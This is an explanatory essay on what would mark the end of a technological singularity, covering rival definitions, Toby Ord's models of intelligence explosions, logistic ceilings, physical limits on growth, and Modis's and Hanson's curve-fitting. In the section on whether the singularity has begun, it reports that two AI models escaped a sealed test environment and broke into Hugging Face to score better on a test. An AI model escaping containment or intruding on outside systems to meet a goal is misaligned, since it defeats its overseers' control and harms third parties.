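# When a technological singularity would be over, and what the world would be like afterwards

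## What a singularity is, and what could end

A technological singularity is a period in which technology changes so fast, usually because of machine intelligence, that it fundamentally alters human life. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, for example because its value goes to infinity. Most writing on the subject is about whether and how soon such a period will come, and much less is about when it would be over if people survive it. The end is hard to identify partly because writers have meant different things by the word, and each meaning implies a different ending.

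In a memoir of John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about technology advancing ever faster and changing how people live. According to Ulam, von Neumann thought history seemed to be nearing some singularity "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". A singularity in this sense need not involve machines that think, and because of the qualifier "as we know them", human affairs might still continue in some other form.

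In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good described a mechanism that could produce a singularity. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Quotations of Good sometimes omit that condition, even though it raises the problem of control.

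The term's present use comes from *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay that the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA. Vinge expected the means of creating superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that "shortly after, the human era will be ended". The new minds might be computers, large networks that "wake up", or people with very intimate links to machines or biologically improved brains. He expected whichever came first to speed up progress, including progress towards still greater minds, and to make existing models of the future useless. Vinge thought von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence essential to a singularity. Without it, he thought, the world would merely get a glut of technical riches.

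### Nine meanings and their endings

Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought the word "singularity" had acquired an unfortunately large number of meanings. He listed nine in *An overview of models of technological singularity* and noted that some critics wanted to drop the term. Sandberg was interested in how growth starts and what shape it takes, but each definition also implies something about when a singularity would be over. The right-hand column of the table below states those implications.

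| Meaning | What it refers to | When it would be over |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology, and the economy with it, grows exponentially or faster | When growth stops speeding up |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the making of better technology | When a better tool no longer helps much in making the next |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems make themselves smarter still, in a strong feedback loop | When the loop runs down |
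| Emergence of superintelligence | Minds well beyond the human level appear | At once, since the arrival is all there is to it |
| Prediction horizon | The future becomes impossible to predict from present knowledge | Only if the future becomes legible again |
| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation | When the new organisation is in place |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises payoffs and instability together, up to a crisis | When the crisis has passed and some other dynamic has taken hold |
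| Inflexion point | Growth on an S-shaped curve turns from speeding up to slowing down | At the turn itself |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field reaches infinity at a finite date | Never, on paper; in practice the equation would fail first |

Some of these endings, such as the end of accelerating change, are harder to define than they look. Exponential growth has no point at which it suddenly speeds up. Money at a fixed rate of interest grows by a larger sum every year, but always takes the same time to double. If "acceleration" means that each year brings more new technology than the last, it continues until growth stops being exponential. If it means that the growth rate itself keeps rising, it ends as soon as the doubling time settles, even if it settles at a month. People using different definitions could therefore disagree by centuries about when the same acceleration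 ended.

The intelligence explosion has a clearer end point, at least in principle. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), compared it to a nuclear chain reaction in which each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. By this analogy, the explosion is over when the average drops below one. Improvements might continue after that, but they would no longer multiply. Yudkowsky expected the explosion to produce minds far beyond the human level before it reached physical limits, so the world would be very strange by the time it ended.

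If the singularity is defined as an inflexion point, it is over almost as soon as it arrives. Sandberg's example is knowledge in a universe that holds only a finite number of useful facts. Discovery speeds up while each finding helps with the next, then slows down as the remaining facts get harder to find. The singularity is the middle of the curve, where progress is fastest, and on a symmetrical curve half of all the growth is still to come. A person alive on that day would not sense that anything had ended. Yudkowsky complained that this definition, which came from an old list of questions and answers by the Extropians, an early transhumanist group, gives nobody a reason to care about that moment. His complaint seems right about beginnings, but the definition is more useful for endings, because a statistician could one day date the turn from speeding up to slowing down.

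A phase transition can be more or less complete. Sandberg's biological examples include the appearance of multicellular life, in which separate units merged into a larger whole and often came to depend on it. At first the central control is crude and does little more than coordinate the parts. Later the parts specialise and the control improves. So "in place" could mean when the larger whole first exists or when it works properly, and in evolution these may be very far apart in time. The difference would matter to human beings if they were the parts, as some theorists of a future "super-organism" suppose.

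If the singularity is a prediction horizon, whether it is over depends on who is predicting. Vinge held that people today cannot foresee what follows the arrival of greater minds, but people living after that arrival may still be able to plan for the next decade. The singularity could therefore last for today's observers as long as they live and be over for their descendants, who find their own times ordinary.

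Yudkowsky's essay explains why we can't take the date from one of these meanings and the character of the aftermath from another. It sorts singularity thinking into three schools (accelerating change, prediction horizon, intelligence explosion), which are also the main groupings in Sandberg's survey. The three support one another in their modest forms but contradict one another in their strong forms. Anyone who extends today's smooth curves of computing power to 2099 is assuming that superhuman minds will neither make the future unpredictable nor make progress faster than the curves predict. An end date read off such a curve is therefore useless to someone who believes in either of the other two schools.

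### An event or a period

Sandberg also noticed confusion about whether the singularity is a point in time or a process. Vinge mostly wrote of it as an event. He asks what happens a month or two afterwards, or a day or two, and answers that "we will be in the Post-Human era". On this view the singularity has a date and then an aftermath, and asking when it ends is no deeper a question than asking when the fall of Constantinople ended. The Industrial Revolution is a better comparison for people who think of the singularity as a period, because it went on long enough to have a beginning, a middle and a late stage, and historians can disagree about when it finished.

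A singularity can have an end only if it is a period. The emergence of superintelligence and the inflexion point are events, so for anyone who defines the singularity as one of them, the question is what comes next. Most of the other meanings describe processes, which may not end everywhere at once. Sandberg distinguishes a local singularity, in which one machine or a small group shoots ahead, from a global one that carries the whole economy along. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) makes a related point about the present: an intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to transform daily life, because firms have to redesign their work and governments have to learn. The explosion could therefore be over in the laboratories before it reached most people.

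### What there is to end

Behind the nine meanings there are four things whose ending people might have in mind.

The most obvious thing that could end is the acceleration. Technology would improve at a steadier pace, or stop improving, and people would have time to adjust. Vinge described something like this as the alternative to a singularity. If nobody managed to automate the design of ever more complex hardware, he wrote, performance would level off in the early 2000s, and people would look back on a golden age that was also an end of progress. A singularity could end the same way, with performance leveling off at a much higher point.

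The danger from a singularity could also end. Sandberg's list hardly covers this danger, apart from the complexity disaster, but it was the reason for Good's proviso about docility. It also worries some of the people closest to the technology. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said in December 2026 that his confidence in nothing going wrong for people under full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI without human help, was "not super-high" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). Someone with this worry would call the singularity over when the risk had fallen and looked set to stay low, regardless of the growth curves.

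The human role in deciding what happens could also end. Vinge put the end of the human era right at the start of the singularity, as almost the first consequence of superhuman minds. A writer who sees the singularity as a slow handover from people to machines would put that end at the finish, when the handover is complete. Whether the loss of the human role begins or ends the singularity therefore depends on how the singularity is defined.

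Last, the inability to predict the future might end, and people could again plan for their grandchildren with some idea of the world those grandchildren would live in.

There is no reason to expect these four endings to happen together. Invention could level off after producing weapons that nobody has learned to contain, so the danger would outlast the acceleration. Or machines could run a safe, orderly and fairly predictable world in which people had no say.

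### Whether it has begun

Several of the people building AI say that the singularity is already under way. In June 2025, Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* declared that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". (Nothing that crosses a black hole's event horizon can return.) The essay describes a gradual change, with people in the 2030s still loving their families and swimming in lakes. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularise the term "singularity", expects a more abrupt change, with AI reaching the human level around 2029 and people merging with their machines around 2045.

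Elon Musk, who helped to found OpenAI and now runs a rival, called Moltbook "just the very early stages of the singularity" at the end of January 2026, according to Ma (2026), in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*. Moltbook is a social network where AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, post messages to one another. The only measure in Musk's post was that humanity uses much less than a billionth of the Sun's power, which is hard to turn into a test for the singularity.

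The claims grew bolder in July. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment, reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to do better on the test. Days later Altman said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took this to mean that AI can now improve itself, but Altman does not say this in the remarks it quotes. He said only that the moment he and his colleagues used to talk about over lunch, not very seriously, had come. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) identifies that subject as superintelligent AI. Musk's reason, according to Axios, was that "AI is already superhuman at many things". Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, had claimed only "the foothills of the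 singularity".

By 22 November Musk had a stronger test and said that AI had passed it. *Elon Musk* (Mark, 2026) reproduces his post, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", followed by "Welcome to the Singularity". Altman, however, said in a 6 December podcast, reported by Sanders, that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", more than four months after saying humanity was already in it. A charitable reading is that the threshold had moved. In December Altman described full recursive self-improvement as a button nobody had yet pushed. He wanted governments to limit how far AI may outstrip people, so that people can still "make good predictions about the future". He thought the limit need not be permanent because people will get smarter too, which is one of the few suggestions from anyone in the industry about how a prediction horizon might end.

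Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, makes the best worked-out case that a singularity has begun. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) uses a test close to Good's, that AI produces new knowledge and some of that knowledge goes into building better AI. The first half is now beyond serious doubt. Bauschard's list of results from the autumn of 2026 includes a "claimed proof" of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. A mathematician at the AI company Anthropic found the proof with its model Claude and released it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The evidence for the second half is weaker. One of Bauschard's examples is an OpenAI proof about matrix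 multiplication, the basic operation of modern AI. It lowers the known bound on the exponent, which describes how the number of operations grows with the size of the matrices, from about 2.37 to 9/4. But the bound applies as matrices become larger without limit, and it doesn't by itself make any present-day model cheaper to train.

It is also unclear how strong the loop has to be, because nobody has set a threshold between the weakest and strongest versions. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, remarked in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* that people have used tools to make better tools since the age of flint. If any feedback counts, the singularity began in the Stone Age. If it requires the full loop, with AI building its successors under minimal human guidance, then Axios was right to report in August that the industry hadn't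 got there, because people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computers.

In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter read Vinge's definition as requiring machines to improve themselves repeatedly and to exceed human intelligence, and say that today's systems do neither. Their main argument on self-improvement is that a model's internal settings stay fixed after training, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. This seems to miss Good's idea, in which a machine designs a better machine and doesn't have to rewrite itself while running. Their stronger argument is that people still start and steer every round of improvement. They also doubt that it makes sense to ask whether machines exceed human intelligence, because they think no single scale of intelligence applies to both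 people and machines. If they are right, no one could ever observe a machine crossing Vinge's threshold.

Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group, whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, looks for a loss of control and an AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself. The July models were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of the industry, wrote that the singularity goes beyond a machine that can do whatever an expert can, and called the idea that AI had reached it "laughable". He points to ten tasks, devised with the AI researcher Miles Brundage, that AI would have to do as well as the best human experts. They include writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. The Riemann proof is probably a discovery of that calibre, although mathematics has no Nobel Prize,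 but it doesn't show that AI can write the screenplays. For the neuroscientist Anil Seth, the singularity has to be good at everything and change everything. He also warns that an exponential curve looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind from every point along it, so people at any point could feel that the critical moment is now.

Even people who agree on what would count as a singularity may disagree about whether it has begun, as two South African specialists did in *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (Van Rooyen, 2026). Still, each test for a beginning suggests what would count as an end, if any. If a feedback loop starts the singularity, the singularity would end when the loop runs down. If it starts with a loss of control, it would end when people regained control or lost it so completely that there was no longer any contest. Musk's test suggests no end, since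 a world with superintelligence will presumably continue to have it.

### Why the survivors are the hard case

Human extinction would settle the question of when the singularity is over, but only in a trivial way, whichever of the nine meanings one prefers. Machines might go on improving for a million years afterwards, and the acceleration would arguably still be running, but no humans would be left for whom that mattered.

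So the cases that need thought are the ones short of extinction, and not all of them are happy. Vinge considered the physical extinction of the human race one possibility, but suspected that it might not be the scariest. He imagined minds of roughly human ability working as components of far greater ones. Some would be very like people, but so devoted to a single task that in 1993 they would have been put in a mental hospital. Vinge wrote that none of these creatures need be flesh and blood, yet they might be the nearest thing to humans in the new world. Anyone asking whether the singularity was over for the survivors would first have to decide whether to count these creatures among them.

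## It ends when progress levels off

A singularity would most naturally end with change slowing down. There is good reason to expect this, because growth that feeds on itself uses something up, whether food, fuel, space or easy discoveries, and it slows as that thing gets scarce. This has already happened to the human population. Several researchers found that its size through history fitted a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a definite date, but Sandberg points out that the population has not followed the curve since 1970. In a revised model that allows for the limits of human reproduction, population growth stopped speeding up in about 2000.

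If machine intelligence also levels off, the singularity is the steep part of an S-shaped curve and ends near the top. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord worked out what it would take for self-improving AI to grow explosively and what would eventually stop that growth.

### How growth could reach infinity

Ord starts from an equation that economists often use for growth that feeds on itself:

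dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the AI's capability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r describes how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. If r is 0, there is no feedback and A rises at a constant speed. If r is 1, a system that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, so growth is exponential and the doubling time is constant. If r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed of improvement, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

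If r is 2 and the first doubling takes a month, the second takes half a month, the third a quarter, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into two months, after which A is infinite. An equation whose value goes to infinity at a definite date has a finite-time singularity. This happens even if r is only slightly above 1. With r at 1.1, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the last, and A becomes infinite in about fifteen months. With r at exactly 1, every doubling takes a month, so A keeps growing but never becomes infinite.

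Whether r is above 1 for AI research depends on two opposing effects. More researchers get more done, though less than proportionally, because they duplicate one another's work. But ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. In the models Ord discusses, A measures how efficiently AI uses computing power, so raising A also increases the amount of research labour. The exponent is then r = 1 + λ − β, where λ describes how much extra labour helps and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth is explosive if λ is larger than β. Ord remarks that this is strictly a "labour explosion", since the machines need less computing power to run and become more numerous, but don't necessarily become cleverer.

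Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes A would go to infinity. In the example where r is 2, capability would rise from a million times its starting level to a billion times in about five seconds. Nobody could design, train and test a new system in that time, let alone ten in succession.

### Why a floor on generation time matters

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but real self-improvement comes in rounds, because each system has to be built before it can help build a better one. Ord compares this to the howl of a microphone placed too close to its loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to return to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps too short for most listeners to notice. A round of AI development can take months or years, and steps that long change the mathematics.

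Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If it can never fall below some minimum, even a minute, then only a finite number of rounds fit between today and any later date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability can't reach infinity by any date. A rule such as r = 2, which would produce a finite-time singularity in the smooth equation, produces only very fast growth when the rounds have a fixed length.

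Progress can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds of improvement shrink towards zero quickly enough. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AIs that run on computers do the research that makes computers faster. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the AIs then work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on, and computer speed reaches infinity after four years. But if the rounds took one year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, their total length would have no limit and there would be no singularity.

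In general, capability goes to infinity at a finite date if, and only if, the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. The size of each gain matters surprisingly little. A system that gained one unit per generation would reach infinity if each generation took half as long as the last. Even a system that multiplied its capability enormously in every generation would not get there by a finite date if its generation times shrank too slowly to add up to a finite total.

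Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades. Improving pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a model, takes months. An AI can redesign its own scaffold, the software around the model, in seconds, but the scaffold is only a small part of the system, and the AI would soon run out of ways to improve it.

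A floor on generation time stops the growth rate from rising, but growth continues. If every round takes the same time and multiplies capability by the same factor, growth is exponential and could in principle go on forever. It has to be ended by a ceiling on capability.

### Phases and ceilings

A floor on the length of research rounds and a ceiling on capability together give a sequence of phases that Ord finds quite plausible. At first people do all the research, and capability doubles at a steady human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and each doubling comes sooner than the last, so growth is super-exponential. Once research is fully automated and the rounds are about as short as they can get, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, capability approaches its ceiling and levels off. This sequence assumes that each round multiplies capability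 by a constant factor. If each round added a constant amount instead, growth in the machine-speed phase would be linear.

Governments could also limit how fast AI improves itself. The restrictions Ord considers include a limit on monthly gains in capability and compulsory pauses at certain capability levels. A monthly limit set as a percentage would keep growth from being faster than exponential, as would a minimum time between generations.

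The ceiling could be at very different heights. An explosion might stall early because of limitations in the AI that started it, or because it runs short of training data, especially in fields where much of what experts know is hard to put into words. The best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible algorithm, and the best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows. A higher ceiling is the most intelligence that a given amount of matter and energy could produce. The Sun is one of some 200 billion stars in the galaxy, so a mind confined to the solar system might remain well below one that could draw on the others. The last ceiling is the limit of intelligence itself. A perfect reasoner would still have to do experiments to learn about the world, would fail to predict some chaotic systems, and could lose a game whose rules favoured its opponent.

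Ord criticises the habit of assuming that an intelligence explosion stops only at this last ceiling, and then describing its product as all-knowing or perfectly rational. Growth may slow because little is left to improve, or because the system's size and complexity make it harder to improve. In the second case, growth could stop well short of the best that is possible.

### An example with numbers

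The simplest curve that rises exponentially and then levels off is the logistic curve, given by dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K), where K is the ceiling. The term in brackets is the fraction of K still to be gained. At the start this fraction is almost 1, so growth is almost exactly exponential. As A approaches K, the fraction falls towards zero, and so does growth.

Suppose that capability doubles every month at first and that the ceiling is a million times the starting level. Multiplying by a million takes about twenty doublings, so the inflexion point, at half the ceiling, comes near month 20. Capability reaches 99% of the ceiling near month 27. If the ceiling is a thousand times higher, both points come only about ten months later, because a factor of a thousand is only ten more doublings.

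| Point on the curve | Ceiling a million times the start | Ceiling a billion times the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the ceiling | month 13 | month 23 |
| 50% (the inflexion point) | month 20 | month 30 |
| 90% | month 23 | month 33 |
| 99% | month 27 | month 37 |

The date of the end depends much more on the doubling time than on how good the machines could eventually get. If capability doubled once a year instead of once a month, the inflexion point would come after 20 years and the 99% mark after 27.

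The ceiling would be hard to predict. At month 10, capability has risen a thousandfold, but it is at only 0.1% of the ceiling, and its growth rate has fallen by just 0.1%. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* explains that the early part of a logistic curve is so close to an exponential that it gives hardly any information about the ceiling or the turning point. Progress also might not follow a logistic curve, which is symmetrical. It might climb quickly and then take decades over the last few per cent.

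### Three dates for one ending

"Levelling off" could refer to any of three dates, which may be far apart: when the growth rate stops rising, the inflexion point, and when capability gets close to its ceiling. If month 0 in the example is the start of Ord's machine-speed phase, the growth rate stops rising at month 0, the inflexion point comes at month 20, and capability is near its ceiling at month 27.

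Strictly speaking, the acceleration ends at the earliest date. Choosing this date as the end of the singularity would make most sense if the new steady rate lasted a long time, as the economist Robin Hanson thinks earlier steady rates did. In the example, this choice looks absurd because almost all of the millionfold rise is still to come.

The inflexion point is harder to judge. Half the growth is still to come, but nineteen of the twenty doublings are over. If the difference that AI makes to people's lives depends on how many times better it gets, month 20 is very nearly the end. But if it depends on how much is added each month, month 20 is the height of the singularity, with capability rising about 250,000 times as fast as at the start. The inflexion point is also an awkward marker because it depends on the scale. On a logarithmic scale, the same logistic curve has no inflexion point,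 since it bends downwards from the beginning.

Arrival near the ceiling seems the best of the three dates for people living through the singularity, because it is the only one after which no large improvement remains. But at the 99% mark, capability is still rising almost 10,000 times as fast in absolute terms as it did in month 0, even though it grows by less than 1% a month. It doesn't slow to its original pace until about month 40.

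### Technological maturity

The highest ceiling that could mark the end is technological maturity, the possession of nearly all the capabilities that physics and resources allow. *The Future of Humanity*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), gives a reason to think that civilisation would eventually get there. According to his Technological Completion Conjecture, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, provided that scientific and technological efforts do not "effectively cease". Bostrom uses "technology" broadly, to cover institutions and techniques as well as machines, so it includes language and double-entry bookkeeping.

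The argument for the conjecture is that the order of discovery matters less in the long run. Governments may fund one line of research and neglect another, so some capabilities arrive decades before others. But as general knowledge and instruments improve, the neglected line gets easier, until a tiny effort is enough to finish it.

Bostrom says the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of effort would reach it. Or it might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do, even though other research continues. The condition could also fail if research stopped before it was complete. A permanent worldwide ban on AI research, for example, could make AI progress level off far short of maturity.

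Defining the end as technological maturity has the advantage of making it final, because by definition nothing important is left to invent. Bostrom points out that an endpoint can also be easier to predict than the route to it, just as a traveller's location after one hour may be hard to predict even when she is certain to reach her destination within five. Engineers can already use known physics and computer simulation to study some machines that nobody can yet build, so they can list part of what a mature civilisation would be able to do. They can't infer from the list what the civilisation would choose to do because, as Bostrom notes, having a capability doesn't mean using it.

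The disadvantage is that maturity could come very late. Capability might reach 99% of some sensible ceiling within a few years, while the last important invention took another ten thousand years. People living in the meantime would not notice the remaining progress.

### What physics allows

Even a civilisation that had invented everything could keep growing by using more matter and energy, but it couldn't grow exponentially forever. Nothing travels faster than light, so after a time t a civilisation can have spread no further than ct from where it started, where c is the speed of light. The volume within its reach is at most 4πc³t³/3. As Sandberg says, its resources can therefore eventually grow no faster than roughly the cube of time. Such growth never stops, but its percentage rate keeps falling. A civilisation that had expanded at the speed of light for a thousand years would need another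 260 years to double its volume, and after a million years it would need another 260,000.

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, April 2026) estimates how soon exponential growth in energy use would run into limits of this kind. It starts from present world demand and calculates when demand would exceed the sunlight that falls on Earth, the heat that Earth can radiate away, the heavy hydrogen in the oceans that could fuel fusion, and the whole output of the Sun. Each time is a coefficient, which depends mainly on the logarithm of the resource's size, divided by the growth rate. The coefficients give the following times.

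| Limit | Energy use grows 3% a year | Energy use grows 15% a year |
|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 300 years | 60 years |
| Waste heat brings Earth's surface to 100 °C | 330 years | 70 years |
| All the oceans' fusion fuel | 680 years | 150 years |
| The Sun's entire output | 1,020 years | 200 years |
| The speed of light | 1,340 years | 240 years |

Nachtrieb and Smith derive the light-speed limit by imagining a civilisation that expands to more and more stars. Its energy supply grows with the cube of its radius, so for energy to grow by 15% a year, the radius has to grow by about 5% a year. At a radius of 20 light years, 5% is one light year, so the edge of the civilisation would have to move at the speed of light. Beyond that point the growth rate has to fall. At 3% a year, the civilisation reaches the limit at a radius of 100 light years, which is still a small distance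 in a galaxy about 100,000 light years across.

These are limits on exponential growth, not forecasts. The calculation holds growth constant at 15%, a rate taken from the recent growth in demand from AI, which used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that might slow growth much sooner, including the cost of electricity and a shortage of training data. People would also be in desperate trouble long before the heat limit, at which the oceans would boil.

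A more serious objection is that computers might do far more with the same power, so capability could keep rising after energy use had levelled off. But this only postpones the ceiling. If there is a maximum amount of energy and a maximum amount of intelligence per unit of energy, there is also a maximum amount of intelligence. Faster growth would also reach physical limits sooner. Only about 44 doublings separate today's energy use from the total output of the Sun, so an explosion that doubled its energy use every month would need the Sun's entire output in less than four years, and would have to stop doubling long before then.

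### Whether the slowdown has started

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, thinks the turning point is about now. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) collected 302 dates from thirteen lists of great events and grouped them into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next one. He assumed that all 28 were equally important, so the shorter the gap after a milestone, the more complexity it must have added. He then fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to these complexity values, with the milestone's number instead of its date on the horizontal axis.

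The logistic curve did somewhat better, with a confidence level of 70% against 30% for the exponential curve. On the logistic curve, the rate of change peaked in about 1990, and the next milestones would come around 2038, 2083 and 2152. On the exponential curve, the gaps between milestones would keep shrinking by a constant factor, as in Solomonoff's example. The next milestone would come after about 13 years, another 6 years later and another 3 years after that, and all the milestones there could ever be would have arrived by about 2026.

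That has clearly not happened. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024), an update based on a 2021 talk, says the exponential curve had predicted five new milestones, but Modis had seen none. It forecasts the next two for around 2033 and 2078. But *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) accepts AI as a milestone and dates it to 2023, ten years earlier than forecast. This version drops the early universe and uses 14 human milestones, beginning with the domestication of fire. It forecasts the next milestone for 2050 to 2052 and another for 2085 to 2092, each adding less complexity than the last. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, May 2026) keeps the fit and puts society near its peak of complexity, but calls the method approximate and heuristic.

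The usual objection is that the milestones are hand-picked. Sandberg warns that it is easy to choose events that fit one's expectations, even without meaning to, and that recent events seem more dramatic because people remember them better. Modis abandoned his first list, drawn up with colleagues, after critics said that it could be biased. Of the twelve lists by other people that he used in 2002, only the astronomer Carl Sagan's covered the twentieth century, and Modis thought its dates for that period were unreliable, so he added his own list. For the 2025 version he wrote to more than a hundred Nobel laureates, but he also included 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited.

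Modis takes the problem of memory seriously. He recalls a woman telling him that he should have included Facebook, which she thought was as important as the Internet, and he wonders whether people a thousand years from now will have heard of either. He replies that the shape of the curve depends mostly on the six latest milestones, from the Renaissance onwards, and that people are unlikely to have forgotten anything of the highest importance from so recent a period. That may be true, but it doesn't address the opposite problem, that some of the recent entries might not belong on the list.

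A worse problem is that the data don't yet show a slowdown. The last five gaps between Modis's human milestones are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, and no gap on the list is longer than the one before it. The slowdown comes from the decision to fit a curve that must eventually turn down, and a close fit to the rising half doesn't show that there will be a falling half. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* makes a similar point about the original milestones, which could be either the first half of a logistic curve or the approach to a singularity. Ray Kurzweil used the same 28 milestones to argue that change is still accelerating. The next few years may not settle the matter. If AI keeps producing remarkable results, Modis can treat them all as part of the 2023 milestone while someone else counts each as a new one, and they will get opposite curves.

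Still, the failure of the exponential forecast shows that a curve can fit the whole of history reasonably well and yet wrongly predict a rise to infinity within a generation.

### Things that may have no ceiling

The argument so far is based on the assumption that whatever is growing has a maximum. Sandberg doubts that this is obviously true of knowledge, culture or value, which may not depend much on physical resources.

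Knowledge is the easiest of the three to deal with, at least if it has to be stored. Physics limits how much information fits into a given space with a given amount of energy. For one kilogram of matter about a metre across, Sandberg puts the limit at around 10^43 bits. Starting from a single bit, it takes about 143 doublings to reach that limit, or less than twelve years at one doubling a month. Even if there are infinitely many theorems to prove, the number stored can't keep doubling for long.

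Value is different, because a better poem needn't take up more room than a worse one. No law of physics limits how good a life, a friendship or a piece of music can be. Sandberg allows that other forms of value might keep growing after knowledge had reached its limit. But culture can change while technology stands still. Composers still write new music for the piano, which has changed little in the last hundred years. If technology levelled off, people might go on creating new art and new ways of living forever, and they could still reasonably say that the singularity was over. Only someone who cared about how fast human life changes, whatever the cause, would need another test for when the singularity had ended.

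A measurement that goes to infinity also doesn't prove that there is no ceiling. Ord gives the example of the average time that a machine works before making a mistake. If the machine becomes perfectly reliable, this time becomes infinite, but its success rate has only risen to 100%. The machine might still be poor at everything else.

### A plateau that doesn't last

The greatest difficulty for this criterion is that a plateau may be limited to one technology. If progress stops because engineers have got all they can out of silicon chips or neural networks, it could start again when somebody finds a replacement. Kurzweil's theory of technological progress depends on such replacements. In his account, each paradigm grows exponentially until it exhausts its potential, and then a new one takes over.

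Modis's 2002 work contains some evidence for the same pattern. He found that the pace of change in his milestones had risen in seven steps, among them the evolution of humans, the beginnings of civilisation and the growth of science. Within each step, milestones came closer together for a while and then settled into a roughly regular spacing. He drew the curves by eye because there were too few points for a proper fit, so the pattern is only suggestive. If it is real, the acceleration has already paused six times and resumed each time. Modis expects the next step to be downwards, but the same prediction would have been wrong after any of the first six.

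Suppose that capability in the earlier example levels off at a million times its starting point and stays there for ten years. Then researchers discover a new kind of computing with a ceiling a thousand times higher. Capability again doubles every month at first, and reaches 99% of the new ceiling in about 17 months. During the ten-year plateau, people would have had good reason to think the singularity was over. Historians could later describe the whole period as one singularity with a long pause or as two singularities, much as they divide the Industrial Revolution into a first and a second. If two is the better description, people were right during the plateau to think that the first singularity had ended.

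How long a plateau must last to count as an end is partly a matter of choice. Ten years might give people time to retrain and governments time to catch up, but ten months would not. Even a long plateau can't guarantee that growth won't resume, and Ord's analysis implies that measurements over a limited period can't either. Technological maturity would rule out further growth, at least growth that depends on new inventions. But Bostrom's conjecture gives no date for maturity, and a civilisation that had stopped finding new technologies might not know whether it had found them all or had failed to find the rest.

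## It ends when growth settles at a new rate

Acceleration can also end without a plateau, if growth settles at a steady rate much higher than the old one. On this view, a singularity is a transition from one steady growth rate to another, and it is over once the new rate holds, however fast that is. The world economy now doubles every 15 to 20 years. A medieval farmer would have found this incredible, but people who have grown up with it think it is normal, and their governments worry when growth slows.

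Robin Hanson of George Mason University has worked out this view in the most detail. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) models two million years of history as a series of growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly constant rate. Ten years later, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he used "singularity" to mean the switch from one mode to the next. By this definition, humanity has already lived through two singularities, the arrival of farming and the Industrial Revolution.

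### Foraging, farming and industry

Hanson used 54 estimates of world product, the value of everything the economy produces. Nobody kept accounts for most of those two million years, so the economic historian Brad De Long inferred the early figures from estimates of population. Population is a reasonable guide because until a few centuries ago most people lived near subsistence, and a more productive economy mainly fed more people. Hanson found that three exponential curves, joined by transitions of adjustable sharpness, fitted the estimates with an average error of 1.7%. His rounded figures for 2008 are as follows.

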